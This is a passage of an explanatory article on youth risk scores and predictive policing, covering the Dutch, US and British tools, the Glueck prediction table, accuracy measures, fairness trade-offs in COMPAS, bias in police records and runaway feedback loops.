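# Predictive policing and risk scores for young people: accuracy, bias and harm

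## How young people are scored for future offending

A youth risk score is a number or a category, such as "medium", that estimates how likely a young person is to offend. Police forces, youth justice services and government researchers calculate these scores from records about the young person and sometimes the parents. Agencies can use them to decide whom to assess more closely, whom to offer help and whom to watch. The practice is a branch of predictive policing, the use of past data to forecast crime. It also extends to schools, hospitals and child protection. Some of the children scored have never committed an offence.

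### From record to action

The Netherlands has a national set of instruments for suspects aged 12 to 17. When a young person comes in as a suspect, a computer calculates their risk of reoffending from facts the police already hold, according to WODC (2021), the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry. The state secretary for justice, Struycken (2025), told parliament that this step, called Preselect Recidive, gives a first estimate. A fuller assessment follows if the estimate is medium or high, if the offence is serious, or if the police keep the suspect in custody.

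Most of the decisions that shape a young person's risk score are made before the assessment, starting with the developers' choice of records. In the Dutch case, they used static factors from police files, meaning facts that stay fixed, rather than dynamic ones such as current drug use. A boy's score therefore doesn't change if he gives up drugs after his last arrest.

The developers also choose which recorded event counts as offending, because no database records offending itself. In New South Wales, Min-Taec Kim and Fan Cheng of BOCSAR, the state's crime statistics bureau, counted a formal caution, a referral to a youth justice conference or a matter proven in court, if it came before the child turned 18. If they had counted arrests instead, they would have classed a different set of the same children as offenders.

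Calculating the score is the step that leaves the least room for discretion during an assessment. Developers take past cases with known outcomes, find which facts were associated with reoffending, and give those facts weights. A computer then applies the weights to each new young person. Developers or the agency must also choose the cut-off between "low" and "medium" risk. No calculation can settle this for them, because it depends on how many mistakes of each kind they will accept. A lower cut-off flags more of the young people who will reoffend, but also more of those who won't.

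Front-line staff often decide how to act on a score. In *Calculating children*, Evers describes ProKid 23-, another Dutch police system, which was then in development. Any police registration of a person under 23 triggers a score. An officer then reviews the score and decides whether to refer the person to youth welfare or child protection services.

In *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) group the people responsible for these tools into developers, decision-makers (such as a chief constable who picks a tool) and oversight committees. They warn that police forces often use tools where few or no staff could tell if a model had stopped working properly.

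### Four kinds of system

After an offence, a trained worker uses an assessment tool, completing a structured questionnaire about the young person and rating the risk of reoffending. Kent and colleagues distinguish two designs. An actuarial tool assigns numbers to factors that correlate with reoffending. In structured professional judgement, the worker considers a fixed list of risks and strengths and then decides the rating.

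Police target lists name people who are to get extra attention because officers expect them to offend. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork with the Los Angeles police, explained one formula in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the record of a US workshop. A person got five points each for a violent crime on file, documented gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. That produced too many names to be useful, so the police added one point for every police contact. Officers received bulletins on the top scorers, with instructions to find, stop and interview them.

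Chicago's list was based on research showing that gun violence spreads through social networks. It included 426 people whom a model rated about 500 times more likely than the average resident to become homicide victims. Three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims over the next year were on the list. Both cities' lists included adults as well as teenagers, as did a list of "prolific offenders" kept by the sheriff of Pasco County, Florida.

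A gang database lists people who police believe belong to a gang or associate with one, usually without scoring them. An entry still works as a prediction once officers act on it, and it can also be an input to a separate scoring formula. In Los Angeles, one such formula gave documented gang affiliation as much weight as a violent crime. Kent and colleagues argue that the ethical duties attached to predictive tools should apply to any classification used to make predictions in practice, whatever its designers intended. They were discussing a domestic abuse questionnaire, but the argument fits gang databases well.

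The remaining kind is a model run on linked records, which join data on the same person across agencies. Kim and Cheng, for example, linked births, child protection, housing, hospital, school, police and fines data from seven New South Wales agencies, covering people born in the state from 1998 to 2000 and their parents. At each age from birth to 17, they predicted who would have a first contact with the justice system before turning 18. This was research on de-identified data, and no caseworker received a name. Such models differ from the other kinds in whom they score, since most of the children will never offend and the earliest predictions are for newborns.

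A real system can fit more than one of these categories. Evers regards ProKid 23- as both predictive policing and a reoffending tool, and says it mixes service, care and control. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that police had used one of the tool's predecessors, ProKid Plus, only once, in July 2016.

All four differ from place-based predictive policing, which forecasts locations. Babuta explains in *Behavioural Analytics in Policing* that the risk to nearby homes rises for a while after a burglary, so past crime data can show where the next one is likely. Software such as PredPol, which academics developed with two Californian police departments, uses this pattern to produce maps for patrols that do not name anyone. Place-based prediction is the much more common technology, according to John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND, who spoke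 at the National Academies workshop.

### The Gluecks' table

Attempts to score children predate police computers. *Unraveling Juvenile Delinquency* (1950), by the married Harvard researchers Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, compared 500 delinquent boys, nearly all in institutions, with 500 Boston schoolboys who had no official record of delinquency. The Gluecks used the differences to build a table of five family factors: the father's discipline, the mother's supervision, the affection of each parent and the cohesiveness of the family.

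Each rating on a factor carried a weight equal to the percentage of boys with that rating who were delinquent, and the rater added up the five weights. In an example from The Harvard Crimson, a father's lax discipline added 59.8 points. A total under 200 meant an 8.2% chance of delinquency, 200 to 249 meant 37%, 250 to 299 meant 63.5%, and 300 or more meant 89.2%. The Gluecks set the cut-off at 250, where the chance rose above 50%.

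The Gluecks wanted to apply their prediction table to six-year-olds. In 1960 The Harvard Crimson reported, from a New York City Youth Board survey, that the table had proved almost 100 per cent accurate. But the sociologist Voss (1963), in *The Predictive Efficiency of the Glueck Social Prediction Table*, found that sixteen of the eighteen validation studies were retrospective. Researchers had taken boys already known to be delinquent and found that they scored high. Such studies do not show how many high scorers become delinquent, or whether a father was harsh or indifferent before his son became delinquent or only afterwards.

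The Youth Board had tested the table prospectively. From 1952 its staff rated boys of about six as they entered two schools in high-delinquency parts of the Bronx, then waited to see which became delinquent. Partway through, the board switched to shortened versions of the table and reported outcomes against those, so Voss had to reconstruct the results for the original. His counts assume that the original table had flagged five of the eleven delinquent boys whom the shortened versions cleared.

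| After nine years | Delinquent | Not delinquent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (250 points or more) | 24 | 46 | 70 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 145 | 151 |
| Total | 30 | 191 | 221 |

### Reading the counts

Four standard measures come straight out of this table.

- The base rate is the share of a group to whom the predicted event happens: 30 of 221 boys, or 13.6%.
- Precision is the share of those flagged to whom it happens: 24 of 70, or 34%.
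- Sensitivity is the share of those to whom it happens whom the tool had flagged: 24 of 30, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of those to whom it does not happen whom the tool flagged anyway: 46 of 191, or 24%.

The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that were wrong. Here, 46 boys were flagged but stayed out of trouble. They made up 24% of all the boys who stayed out of trouble (the false positive rate) and 66% of all the boys flagged (the share of flags that were wrong).

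Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that were correct, was 76.5%. Predicting that no boy would become delinquent would have been 86.4% accurate. Sheldon Glueck had objected to comparisons like this one because such a "prediction" identifies no child at all. His objection has merit, since accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, whether it is used to defend a tool or to criticize it. In Kim and Cheng's data, about 5% of children had justice contact before 18, so a model that flagged nobody would have been about 95% accurate. But the Gluecks' table also had poor precision. Every flagged boy had a predicted chance of delinquency above 50%, but only about one in three became delinquent. The boys were only about fifteen at the last count, so a few more may have become delinquent later.

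Much of the gap comes from the base rate. The Gluecks had built their table on equal numbers of delinquents and non-delinquents, a mix that no ordinary school contains. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With the Bronx values of *s* and *f*, precision is 77% at a base rate of 50%, 34% at 13.6% and 15% at 5%. The tool distinguishes the two groups equally well in all three cases. Precision falls because a lower base rate means there are more boys who will not offend, and so more false positives.

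AUC, the measure that researchers quote most readily, does not show how many children a given cut-off would flag wrongly. It is the chance that a model ranks a random person who later offends above a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Assink, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, worked on a Dutch screening tool that predicts first-time offending from police records alone. The tool scored 0.728 on 886 juveniles whose data had not been used to develop it, which means it would rank a future offender above a non-offender about 73 times in 100.

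### From points to machine learning

Enthusiasm for the Gluecks' table faded, and Weis (1975) titled a paper *The Glueck Social Prediction Table: An Unfulfilled Promise*. The Los Angeles formula still uses the table's method of adding up points, but with police data in place of a home visit.

Machine learning tools work out from data how to combine the facts about a child. Kim and Cheng used gradient boosting, which builds a long series of simple decision trees, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones. The method can handle hundreds of variables (they had 415), and researchers don't have to specify in advance how variables such as school suspensions and child protection reports interact. The resulting model is opaque, so it is hard to explain to a family why a child scored high. Babuta, who interviewed British practitioners, found that the few published evaluations of the newer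 tools dealt almost entirely with statistical validity. There has been little research on whether the tools help the officers who have to use them.

### The case for early identification

Supporters of risk scoring argue for acting early. The Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026) gives the British government's argument that, because 80% of prolific adult offenders received their first caution or conviction as children, identifying and supporting vulnerable children early should benefit everyone, including the children. The government's white paper of May 2026 has a whole chapter on acting before children commit crime, according to Russell Webster's *Intervening early, changing trajectories* (2026). However, like the Gluecks' retrospective studies, the 80% figure starts with known offenders and looks back at their childhoods, so it doesn't show how many cautioned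 children never become prolific offenders.

A stronger argument is that prevention programmes have limited places, so somebody has to choose which children get them. Kim and Cheng point out that whoever chooses is predicting, openly or not, which children will benefit. Better predictions could spare children who need no intervention and find others whom current methods miss. Kim and Cheng also caution that the children at highest risk are not always the ones a programme would help most, a point supporters sometimes omit.

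The people who now make these choices are fallible. Kent and colleagues review evidence that unaided judgements of risk vary with the assessor's politics and with the gender and ethnicity of both the assessor and the person assessed. They cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies that compared tools directly with unstructured judgement, and conclude that the tools are generally more accurate. In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and George Kikuchi asked gun-violence officers and police analysts to name the most dangerous people in their districts, and an algorithm did significantly better than either group. If the police publish a written formula, other people can also inspect it, which they can't do with an officer's hunch.

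This seems right, but doing better than a hunch is a low standard. Hollywood reported that a later Chicago model gave people in its top tier a 27 to 35% chance of shooting someone or being shot within 18 months. That risk is alarming, but most people in the tier would neither shoot anyone nor be shot. The reasons for the risk also varied so much from person to person that the score gave police little guidance. In 2026, members of an advisory panel on youth justice analytics pointed out to British ministers that a high score doesn't create extra places in a service.

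Critics mainly fear bias, labelling and over-policing. There was a hint of bias in the Bronx study, where raters flagged 38% of the Black boys and 17% of the white boys, using a table built on a sample with no Black boys. The raters also assumed at first that a single-parent home could not earn the best mark for cohesiveness. Whether the gap in flagging rates is unfair depends partly on the measure of fairness used. Labelling means that official treatment as an offender may itself push a young person towards offending, or at least towards more recorded offending. Voss thought that arrest, court and detention might change how a boy saw himself and how his family treated him, though he admitted that nobody yet knew the full effects. Brayne saw that the Los Angeles formula alone could lead to over-policing, because each stop added a point, which made another stop more likely.

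## Why one score cannot be fair by every measure

A critic could call the racial gap in the Bronx flagging rates unfair in itself. A defender of the Gluecks' table could reply that what matters is whether flagged Black boys and flagged white boys became delinquent equally often. Both claims can be checked by counting, and both may be right. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. When two groups have different base rates, a score can pass three common tests of fairness at once only if it predicts perfectly.

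### Four definitions of fairness

- Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same observed rate of offending in every group. It answers the complaint that a score of 7 means one thing for a Black child and another for a white child.
- Equal precision means that the same share of flagged children go on to offend in every group. It answers the complaint that the police flag one group on weaker evidence.
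- Equal false positive rates mean that the tool flags the same share of each group's non-offenders. The complaint here is that innocent children in one group attract more suspicion than innocent children in another.
- Equal flagging rates mean that the tool flags the same share of each group as a whole. This answers the complaint that the system singles out one group, whatever the reason.

Calibration concerns every score, while precision concerns only scores at or above the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 5, and most flagged children in one group score 5 while most in the other score 9. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, precision will be higher in the second group. Chouldechova (2017) draws this distinction in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and sets equal flagging aside as hard to justify when the aim is to predict reoffending and better suited to hiring or admissions.

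### The COMPAS dispute

The modern debate began with COMPAS, a tool that scores adult defendants from 1 to 10 and that US courts use in decisions such as bail. Larson, Mattu and colleagues at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), they reported that among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as above "low" risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, correctly answered that a flag was about equally reliable in both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest.

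Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that ProPublica's journalists had mistakenly applied a two-year cut-off to people without a new arrest but not to people with one. This error raised the apparent rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, which made the tool look more precise than it was, but it barely affected the false positive rates.

A gap in false positive rates does not show that a tool uses race. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. They also argued that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race once analysts account for how it treats age. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) disagree in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, estimating that Black people received scores 12 to 19% higher than otherwise similar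 people. But the variables they list do not include the number of earlier arrests, so it is doubtful that the people compared were otherwise similar. Northpointe keeps the formula secret, so nobody outside the company can settle whether COMPAS depends on race. Rudin and her co-authors would demand transparency first, partly because simple published models predict just as well.

Northpointe's defence also depends on how long researchers follow people. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) reports that the same Broward data at first show no detectable racial gap in rearrest within each risk category. After about nine months a gap appears among people rated low risk, so a score that looks calibrated at six months can fail the same test at two years.

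### The arithmetic of the conflict

Chouldechova explained with one equation why ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV for precision, TPR for sensitivity and FPR for the false positive rate. In a group of *N* children, *pN* will offend, and the tool flags TPR × *pN* of them. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones; at a precision of 50%, for instance, that is one false flag for each correct one. Multiply the two to get the number of false flags, then divide by the (1 − *p*)*N* children who will not offend:

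FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

This equation rearranges the formula for precision from the Bronx example. If two groups have the same precision and sensitivity, the only term that can differ is *p*/(1 − *p*), so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Using these rates and the observed precision and sensitivity, the equation gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, almost exactly what the journalists found.

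Now take two groups of 1,000 children and a tool with a precision of 50% and a sensitivity of 40% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 15% |
| Children who will offend | 50 | 150 |
| Correct flags | 20 | 60 |
| False flags | 20 | 60 |
| Children who will not offend | 950 | 850 |
| False positive rate | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| Flagging rate | 4% | 12% |

A child who would never have offended has about a 1 in 48 chance of being flagged in Group A and a 1 in 14 chance in Group B, even though the two children behave identically. The Group B child's recorded data looks more like that of children who will offend, and the tool cannot tell them apart. Equal precision also does not make the tool calibrated. Among unflagged children, 3% offend in Group A and 10% in Group B.

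Some statisticians think the false positive rate is the wrong measure. Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, point out that it takes the outcome as known, whereas a decision-maker has only the forecast and needs to know how often such forecasts are wrong. That is a good argument for showing precision to an officer who is considering a particular person. It is less persuasive for a government deciding whether to adopt the tool, because the government ought to ask how much suspicion will fall on children who do nothing wrong, and in which groups.

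Kleinberg and his co-authors showed that moving the cut-off, or using the full range of scores, does not remove the conflict. They treat the score as a probability and require three things:

- it is calibrated within each group;
- children who will not offend have the same average score, *x*, in both groups;
- children who will offend have the same average score, *y*, in both groups.

Calibration means that a group's scores add up to its number of future offenders. If ten children each have a score of 0.2, two of them should offend. For the two groups above, this gives

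950*x* + 50*y* = 50 and 850*x* + 150*y* = 150.

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction: every child who will not offend scores zero and every child who will offend scores one. The only exception is when the groups' base rates are equal, because the two equations are then the same. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The average score cannot be the same for both groups either, because calibration makes each group's average equal its base rate, here 5% and 15%. The same constraints would apply to a panel of social workers estimating probabilities without a computer.

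The theorem allows the gap to be small when the groups have similar base rates. Berk and Elzarka had data on 300,000 people arraigned in one large American city. After release, 58% of the white defendants and 56% of the Black defendants had no new arrest, and an ordinary machine learning model's error rates for the two groups differed by no more than about two percentage points. More accurate prediction also narrows the gap. If precision in the example rose to 90%, the false positive rates would fall to 0.2% and 0.8%. The ratio between them would stay the same, but far fewer children would be wrongly flagged. Base rates also measure only recorded offending, so part of the difference between groups may reflect how offending is recorded rather than how much occurs.

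### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a separate cut-off for each group. An agency could raise the cut-off for Group B until its false positive rate fell to 2.1%, which would mean 18 false flags instead of 60. If precision stayed at 50%, the tool would also correctly flag only 18 of the 150 future offenders and miss 132, instead of 90. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that matching the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, compared with the 28% the tool had missed.

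In practice, a higher cut-off usually raises precision, so the agency would miss fewer offenders than in the example. But a flag would then mean a higher risk in Group B than in Group A. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best trade-off in some cases, since allowing even small differences in precision can make the errors much more balanced. The agency would have to explain to a family in Group A why it had flagged their son but not a boy in Group B with the same score. It could also equalise the rates by lowering the cut-off for Group A, but that would add 47 false flags there, which seems perverse if a flag does any harm.

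Another approach is to adjust the scores themselves. Berk and Elzarka discarded juvenile arrests and arrests for less serious offences, where police have most discretion, and then trained their model on white defendants only. The model therefore treats everyone as if they were white and cannot have learned any pattern specific to Black defendants. When it forecast a violent arrest for a white defendant, it was wrong 82% of the time, compared with 79% for the model trained on everyone, which suggests that little accuracy was lost. But neither step removes differences in the remaining records, so if a Black defendant has more adult felony arrests, for whatever reason, those arrests still enter the model.

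Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, also tried to deal with that. They again trained on white defendants, then weighted the data so that the records of Black defendants as a group resembled those of white defendants. They also replaced the single forecast with a conformal prediction set, a list of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method sets the length of the list from the size of the model's errors on cases it was not trained on. When the evidence is weak, the list contains both "arrest" and "no arrest", so the decision-maker learns that the tool cannot predict which will occur.

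Berk and Kuchibhotla report error rates with no meaningful racial differences, and argue that Black defendants can gain without any white defendant losing. But their probability guarantee holds only if Black and white people with the same record have the same chance of a new arrest, an assumption they call implausible. They describe their forecasts as projections into a fair world and accept that these may understate the risk of arrest for Black defendants in the present one. The method therefore avoids the impossibility theorem, rather than refuting it, by making the groups alike in its calculations.

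When offending among children is as rare as in Group A, forecasting "will not offend" for every child meets a 90% guarantee. A youth worker therefore learns very little from the guarantee unless the developers also guarantee a success rate among the children who do offend.

### Is the cost of fairness overstated?

Many researchers hold that a fairness constraint makes a tool less accurate, which endangers the public when the tool misses dangerous people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this trade-off has been overstated. Developers measure accuracy against arrests, and police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct. A model that matches arrest records less closely might therefore match actual offending just as well, or even better. They also cite Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that there are almost always several equally accurate models, some with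 smaller racial gaps than others. If so, developers who have not looked for those models cannot justify a racial gap by claiming that reducing it would make the tool less accurate.

Their own results allow a test. They compared ordinary models with constrained ones on 1,244 people from the COMPAS data. About half were Black, and 441 of the 1,244 had a new arrest. One constraint required equal flagging rates, and the other required equalised odds, which means equal false positive rates and equal sensitivity. The counts below combine both groups.

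| Model | Flagged | Flagged, no new arrest | New arrest, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first comparison | 300 | 90 | 231 |
| Equal flagging rates | 23 | 3 | 421 |
| Ordinary, second comparison | 431 | 141 | 151 |
| Equalised odds | 219 | 39 | 261 |

The equal-flagging model achieved parity by flagging almost nobody, only 14 of 621 Black people and 9 of 623 others, so it wrongly flagged few people. It also missed 190 more people with a new arrest than the ordinary model did. Inflated arrest rates for Black people cannot explain the 47 of those who were not Black. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could overcorrect, and say it does not reduce safety only if it corrects by no more than the bias in the arrest data. The equal-flagging model cut the share of Black people flagged from 35% to 2%, which goes far beyond the 12 to 19% skew that they estimate.

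The equalised-odds results support them better. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.5% to 75.9%, while false flags fell by 102 and missed arrests rose by 110. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. But the constraint did not equalise false positive rates. Measured against new arrests, they were still 7.5% for Black people and 2.7% for others, nearly the same ratio as before. Most of the benefit seems to have come from flagging half as many people, which an agency could do by raising the cut-off for everyone.

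So they are right that a loss of accuracy against arrest records is not necessarily a loss of safety, and that critics of fairness constraints should stop treating the two as equal. But they have not shown that the constraints leave safety unchanged. When missed predictions do lead to violence, some groups are also harmed more than others. Berk and Elzarka note that most violent crime takes place within racial groups, so the people harmed by mistaken releases of Black defendants are mainly Black.

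### The measure depends on the action

Chouldechova showed that when a flag brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates lead to unequal average penalties among people who do not reoffend. The gap between two groups' average penalties equals the extra penalty for a flag multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. If a flag brings ten police visits a year, children who would never have offended receive an average of 0.2 visits a year in Group A and 0.7 in Group B. For this use, the false positive rate directly measures the injustice, which remains even if the flag is equally precise for both groups.

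Suppose instead that a flag brings ten weeks of tutoring. The same arithmetic now gives the non-offending children of Group B more tutoring than those of Group A, which is hard to call a harm. The most important mistake is now failing to flag a child who will offend, so sensitivity becomes the measure to compare. It is equal in the example but poor, since 60% of the children who will offend in each group get no tutoring. Equal flagging rates also seem more reasonable for tutoring than for police visits, particularly if many children in every group would benefit and the predictions are weak.

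Agencies make the same judgement when they set a cut-off. If missing a future offender is *c* times as bad as wrongly flagging a child, the agency should flag any child whose risk is above 1/(1 + *c*). If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, the one the Gluecks chose. Chouldechova cites estimates for adult offenders in which a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad, which would put the cut-off between 28% and about 6%. At 6%, an officer who knew only that a child belonged to Group B would have to flag him, along with everyone else in the group. That might be tolerable if flagged children were offered tutoring, but it would be indefensible if they were visited by police. Berk and Kuchibhotla warn that if nobody chooses this ratio, the algorithm will still have one built in, which may be far from what anyone wanted.

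In practice, one score can often lead to several different actions. A ProKid 23- score, for example, can lead to a referral to youth welfare, which a family might welcome, or to child protection, which it might dread. The agency would need to count false flags separately for each kind of referral, because an error rate that is acceptable for an offer of help may be far too high for an investigation of the parents.

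## Police records as a measure of offending

ProPublica's journalists counted a COMPAS prediction as a false positive if the person had no new arrest. Presumably, some of these people had committed offences that nobody detected, and some of the people who were arrested had done nothing. Youth risk scores have the same weakness because they also predict recorded events, such as cautions. An offence is recorded only if somebody notices it, the police identify the child, and an officer deals with it formally instead of sending the child home with a warning.

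In the simplest case,

recorded rate = offending rate × chance that an offence leads to a record.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes predictive policing software trained on police records as "predicting future policing, not future crime". For example, suppose that 20% of the children in each of two neighbourhoods shoplift once in a year, and that police record one in ten of these offences in the first neighbourhood and one in four in the second. The recorded rates are then 2% and 5%. A model trained on these records could be perfectly calibrated to them and still be badly wrong about who shoplifts. Testing it on more police records would not reveal the error.

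Police records can overstate or understate offending. *Outcomes, Data, and Indicators of Violence at the Community Level* describes how heavy patrols in poor neighbourhoods can pick up minor offences that would go unrecorded elsewhere, while residents who distrust the police report less. Recorded crime may also rise just because a new neighbourhood watch encourages people to call the police. A high figure is therefore not necessarily inflated.

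### Comparing records with surveys

Researchers can measure offending without police records by asking people what they have done. Lum and Isaac took rates of drug use from a 2011 national health survey and applied them to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching the demographics of Oakland, California. They compared the resulting estimates with police records. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city and roughly equal across racial groups, but drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are poor and not white. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

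A national survey can't show whether one part of Oakland has unusually heavy drug use, so some of the evenness in the estimates comes from the method. They also count drug users where they live, though police may find them elsewhere. Lum answered the second objection in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, saying that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. Street dealing may explain some of the clustering, but it is hard to see how it could explain a 200-fold gap.

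The gap between police records and actual offending is probably largest for drug offences, because they rarely have a victim who calls the police. The Oakland result therefore can't be applied to robbery or assault. For violence, behaviour does seem to differ between racial and ethnic groups. *Cohort Profile*, an overview of a long-running study of Chicago children, reports such disparities and attributes much of the difference to the very different neighbourhoods where the groups live.

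Child arrest rates can differ greatly by race. *School closures significantly reduced arrests of black and latinx urban youth* covers Boston, Charleston, New York and Pittsburgh in 2019 and 2020. Black children were 26% of the under-18 population and 64% of under-18 arrests, while white children were 27% of the population and 5% of arrests. Per head, police arrested Black children about 13 times as often as white children. Nearly nine in ten of the arrests were in New York, so these figures mostly describe that city. Arrests alone cannot show how much of the gap reflects offending. Holloway, Irgens and colleagues (2024) note in *Youth recidivism* that researchers routinely treat new legal contact as a proxy for continued delinquency, but that few have checked it against what young people say they have done.

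### The British figures

In England and Wales the gap is much smaller at arrest and grows afterwards. The Ministry of Justice's white paper *Cutting Youth Crime. Changing Young Lives* (May 2026) gives these shares for Black children, who are 6% of the population aged 10 to 17.

| Stage | Black children's share | Multiple of population share |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 9% | 1.5 |
| Cautions and sentences | 12% | 2.0 |
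| Custodial remands (custody before trial or sentence) | 26% | 4.3 |
| Children in custody | 22% | 3.7 |

The arrest figure alone cannot distinguish more offending from more policing. The white paper also reports that Black young people are about six times as likely as their peers to be homicide victims. Extra patrols do not raise the count of homicide victims, so this difference in exposure to serious violence is real. It suggests that some of the gap in arrests for serious violence may reflect a difference in offending, though being a victim is no evidence that a particular child is an offender.

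The rise between arrest and custody looks more like unequal treatment, but more serious charges could also produce it. The Youth Justice Board, which oversees youth justice services, therefore adjusted for the offence and demographic factors. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Youth Justice White Paper Overarching Equalities Statement*, courts were still 7 percentage points more likely to remand a Black child in custody than a white child, and 5 points more likely to remand a child of Mixed ethnicity. Black children were also 2 to 8 points more likely to receive custody rather than a Youth Rehabilitation Order, a community sentence. In London, Black children were 15% less likely to get diversion.

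These gaps are evidence of bias, but they don't show how large it is. The adjustment may leave out something the court properly considered, which would make the bias look larger than it is. It may also hide bias, because the recorded offence partly depends on earlier decisions by police and prosecutors. If an officer records one boy's shove as an assault and ignores another's, comparing children with the same recorded offence will not correct for that.

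The outcome a risk score is built to predict matters, because custody data reflect every decision up to sentencing, while arrest data reflect only the earlier ones. If the police divert a white boy and prosecute a Black boy for the same theft, only the Black boy can end up with a conviction in the training data. The ministry accepts in its equalities statement that preventative analytics could amplify biases in historical data and single out ethnic minority children or those with special educational needs for monitoring. It promises safeguards and oversight.

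### How a gap in the records can grow

Lum and Isaac also examined what happens when police act on biased records. They used PredPol's published algorithm, which divides a city into squares and forecasts the crime rate in each one:

forecast = *μ* + the sum, over past recorded crimes, of *θωe*<sup>−*ωt*</sup>.

Here *μ* is the square's baseline rate and *t* is the time since each crime. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by an amount that fades with time; *θ* sets the size of the effect and *ω* sets how quickly it fades. The formula doesn't include race.

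They first ran the algorithm on Oakland's drug records for every day of 2011 and noted which squares it would have flagged for extra policing. Policing those squares would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. This run had no feedback, so the algorithm was only reproducing the imbalance already in the records.

In a second run, they assumed that officers sent to a flagged square would find 20% more crime there. They added the extra crimes to the data, made the next day's forecast, and repeated this through the year. The algorithm estimated an increasingly high probability that most crime was in the flagged squares. Lum notes that this would have happened even if the original records had been accurate. But the result follows from the assumed 20% increase, which nobody had measured in Oakland. The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not involve actual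 predictions. PredPol told Mic (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*) that it leaves out drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the problem as draws from an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. Each ball represents a past crime record, red for A and black for B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

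Suppose the urn starts with 6 red balls for neighbourhood A and 4 black ones for B, and the officer finds a crime on half of all visits to either. Over 100 days, the officer will on average find 30 crimes in 60 days in A and 20 crimes in 40 days in B. The urn then holds 36 red balls and 24 black ones, so A still has 60% of the records. The new records seem to confirm that A has more crime, although the neighbourhoods are identical. In any single run, A's share drifts by chance and then settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the share it settles at is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting numbers.

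The runaway effect appears when the crime rates differ. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 60% of visits to A and 30% of visits to B, and the urn starts with ten balls of each colour. A has two-thirds of the crime, so it should get two-thirds of the visits. But leaving chance aside, A's records quadruple in the time B's take to double.

| Day | Records for A | Records for B | Share of visits to A |
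|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 83 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 350 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 1,950 | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |

The share of the officer's visits that go to A reaches the right level after about twelve weeks, then keeps rising. The officer finds less crime in B both because there is less of it and because the officer is there less often, so in the long run every visit goes to A.

Ensign and colleagues proved that this happens however small the difference in crime rates, giving 10% and 11% as an example. This is a little misleading because the proof doesn't cover speed. At those rates, with ten balls of each colour at the start and again leaving chance aside, the officer would take about nine billion years to reach a 90% share. The process is much faster if the difference is larger or if old records drop out of the data. In a simulation based on Oakland's two neighbourhoods with the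 most recorded drug crime, the urn started with 609 and 379 balls, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The first neighbourhood should have received 57% of the policing, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting essentially all of it.

### What the loop depends on

The loop in the urn needs several things to be true:

- the forecast decides where officers go;
- officers find more crime where they spend more time;
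- their finds go into the next forecast with no allowance for the time spent;
- residents' own reports make up little or none of the data;
- patrols do not deter crime.

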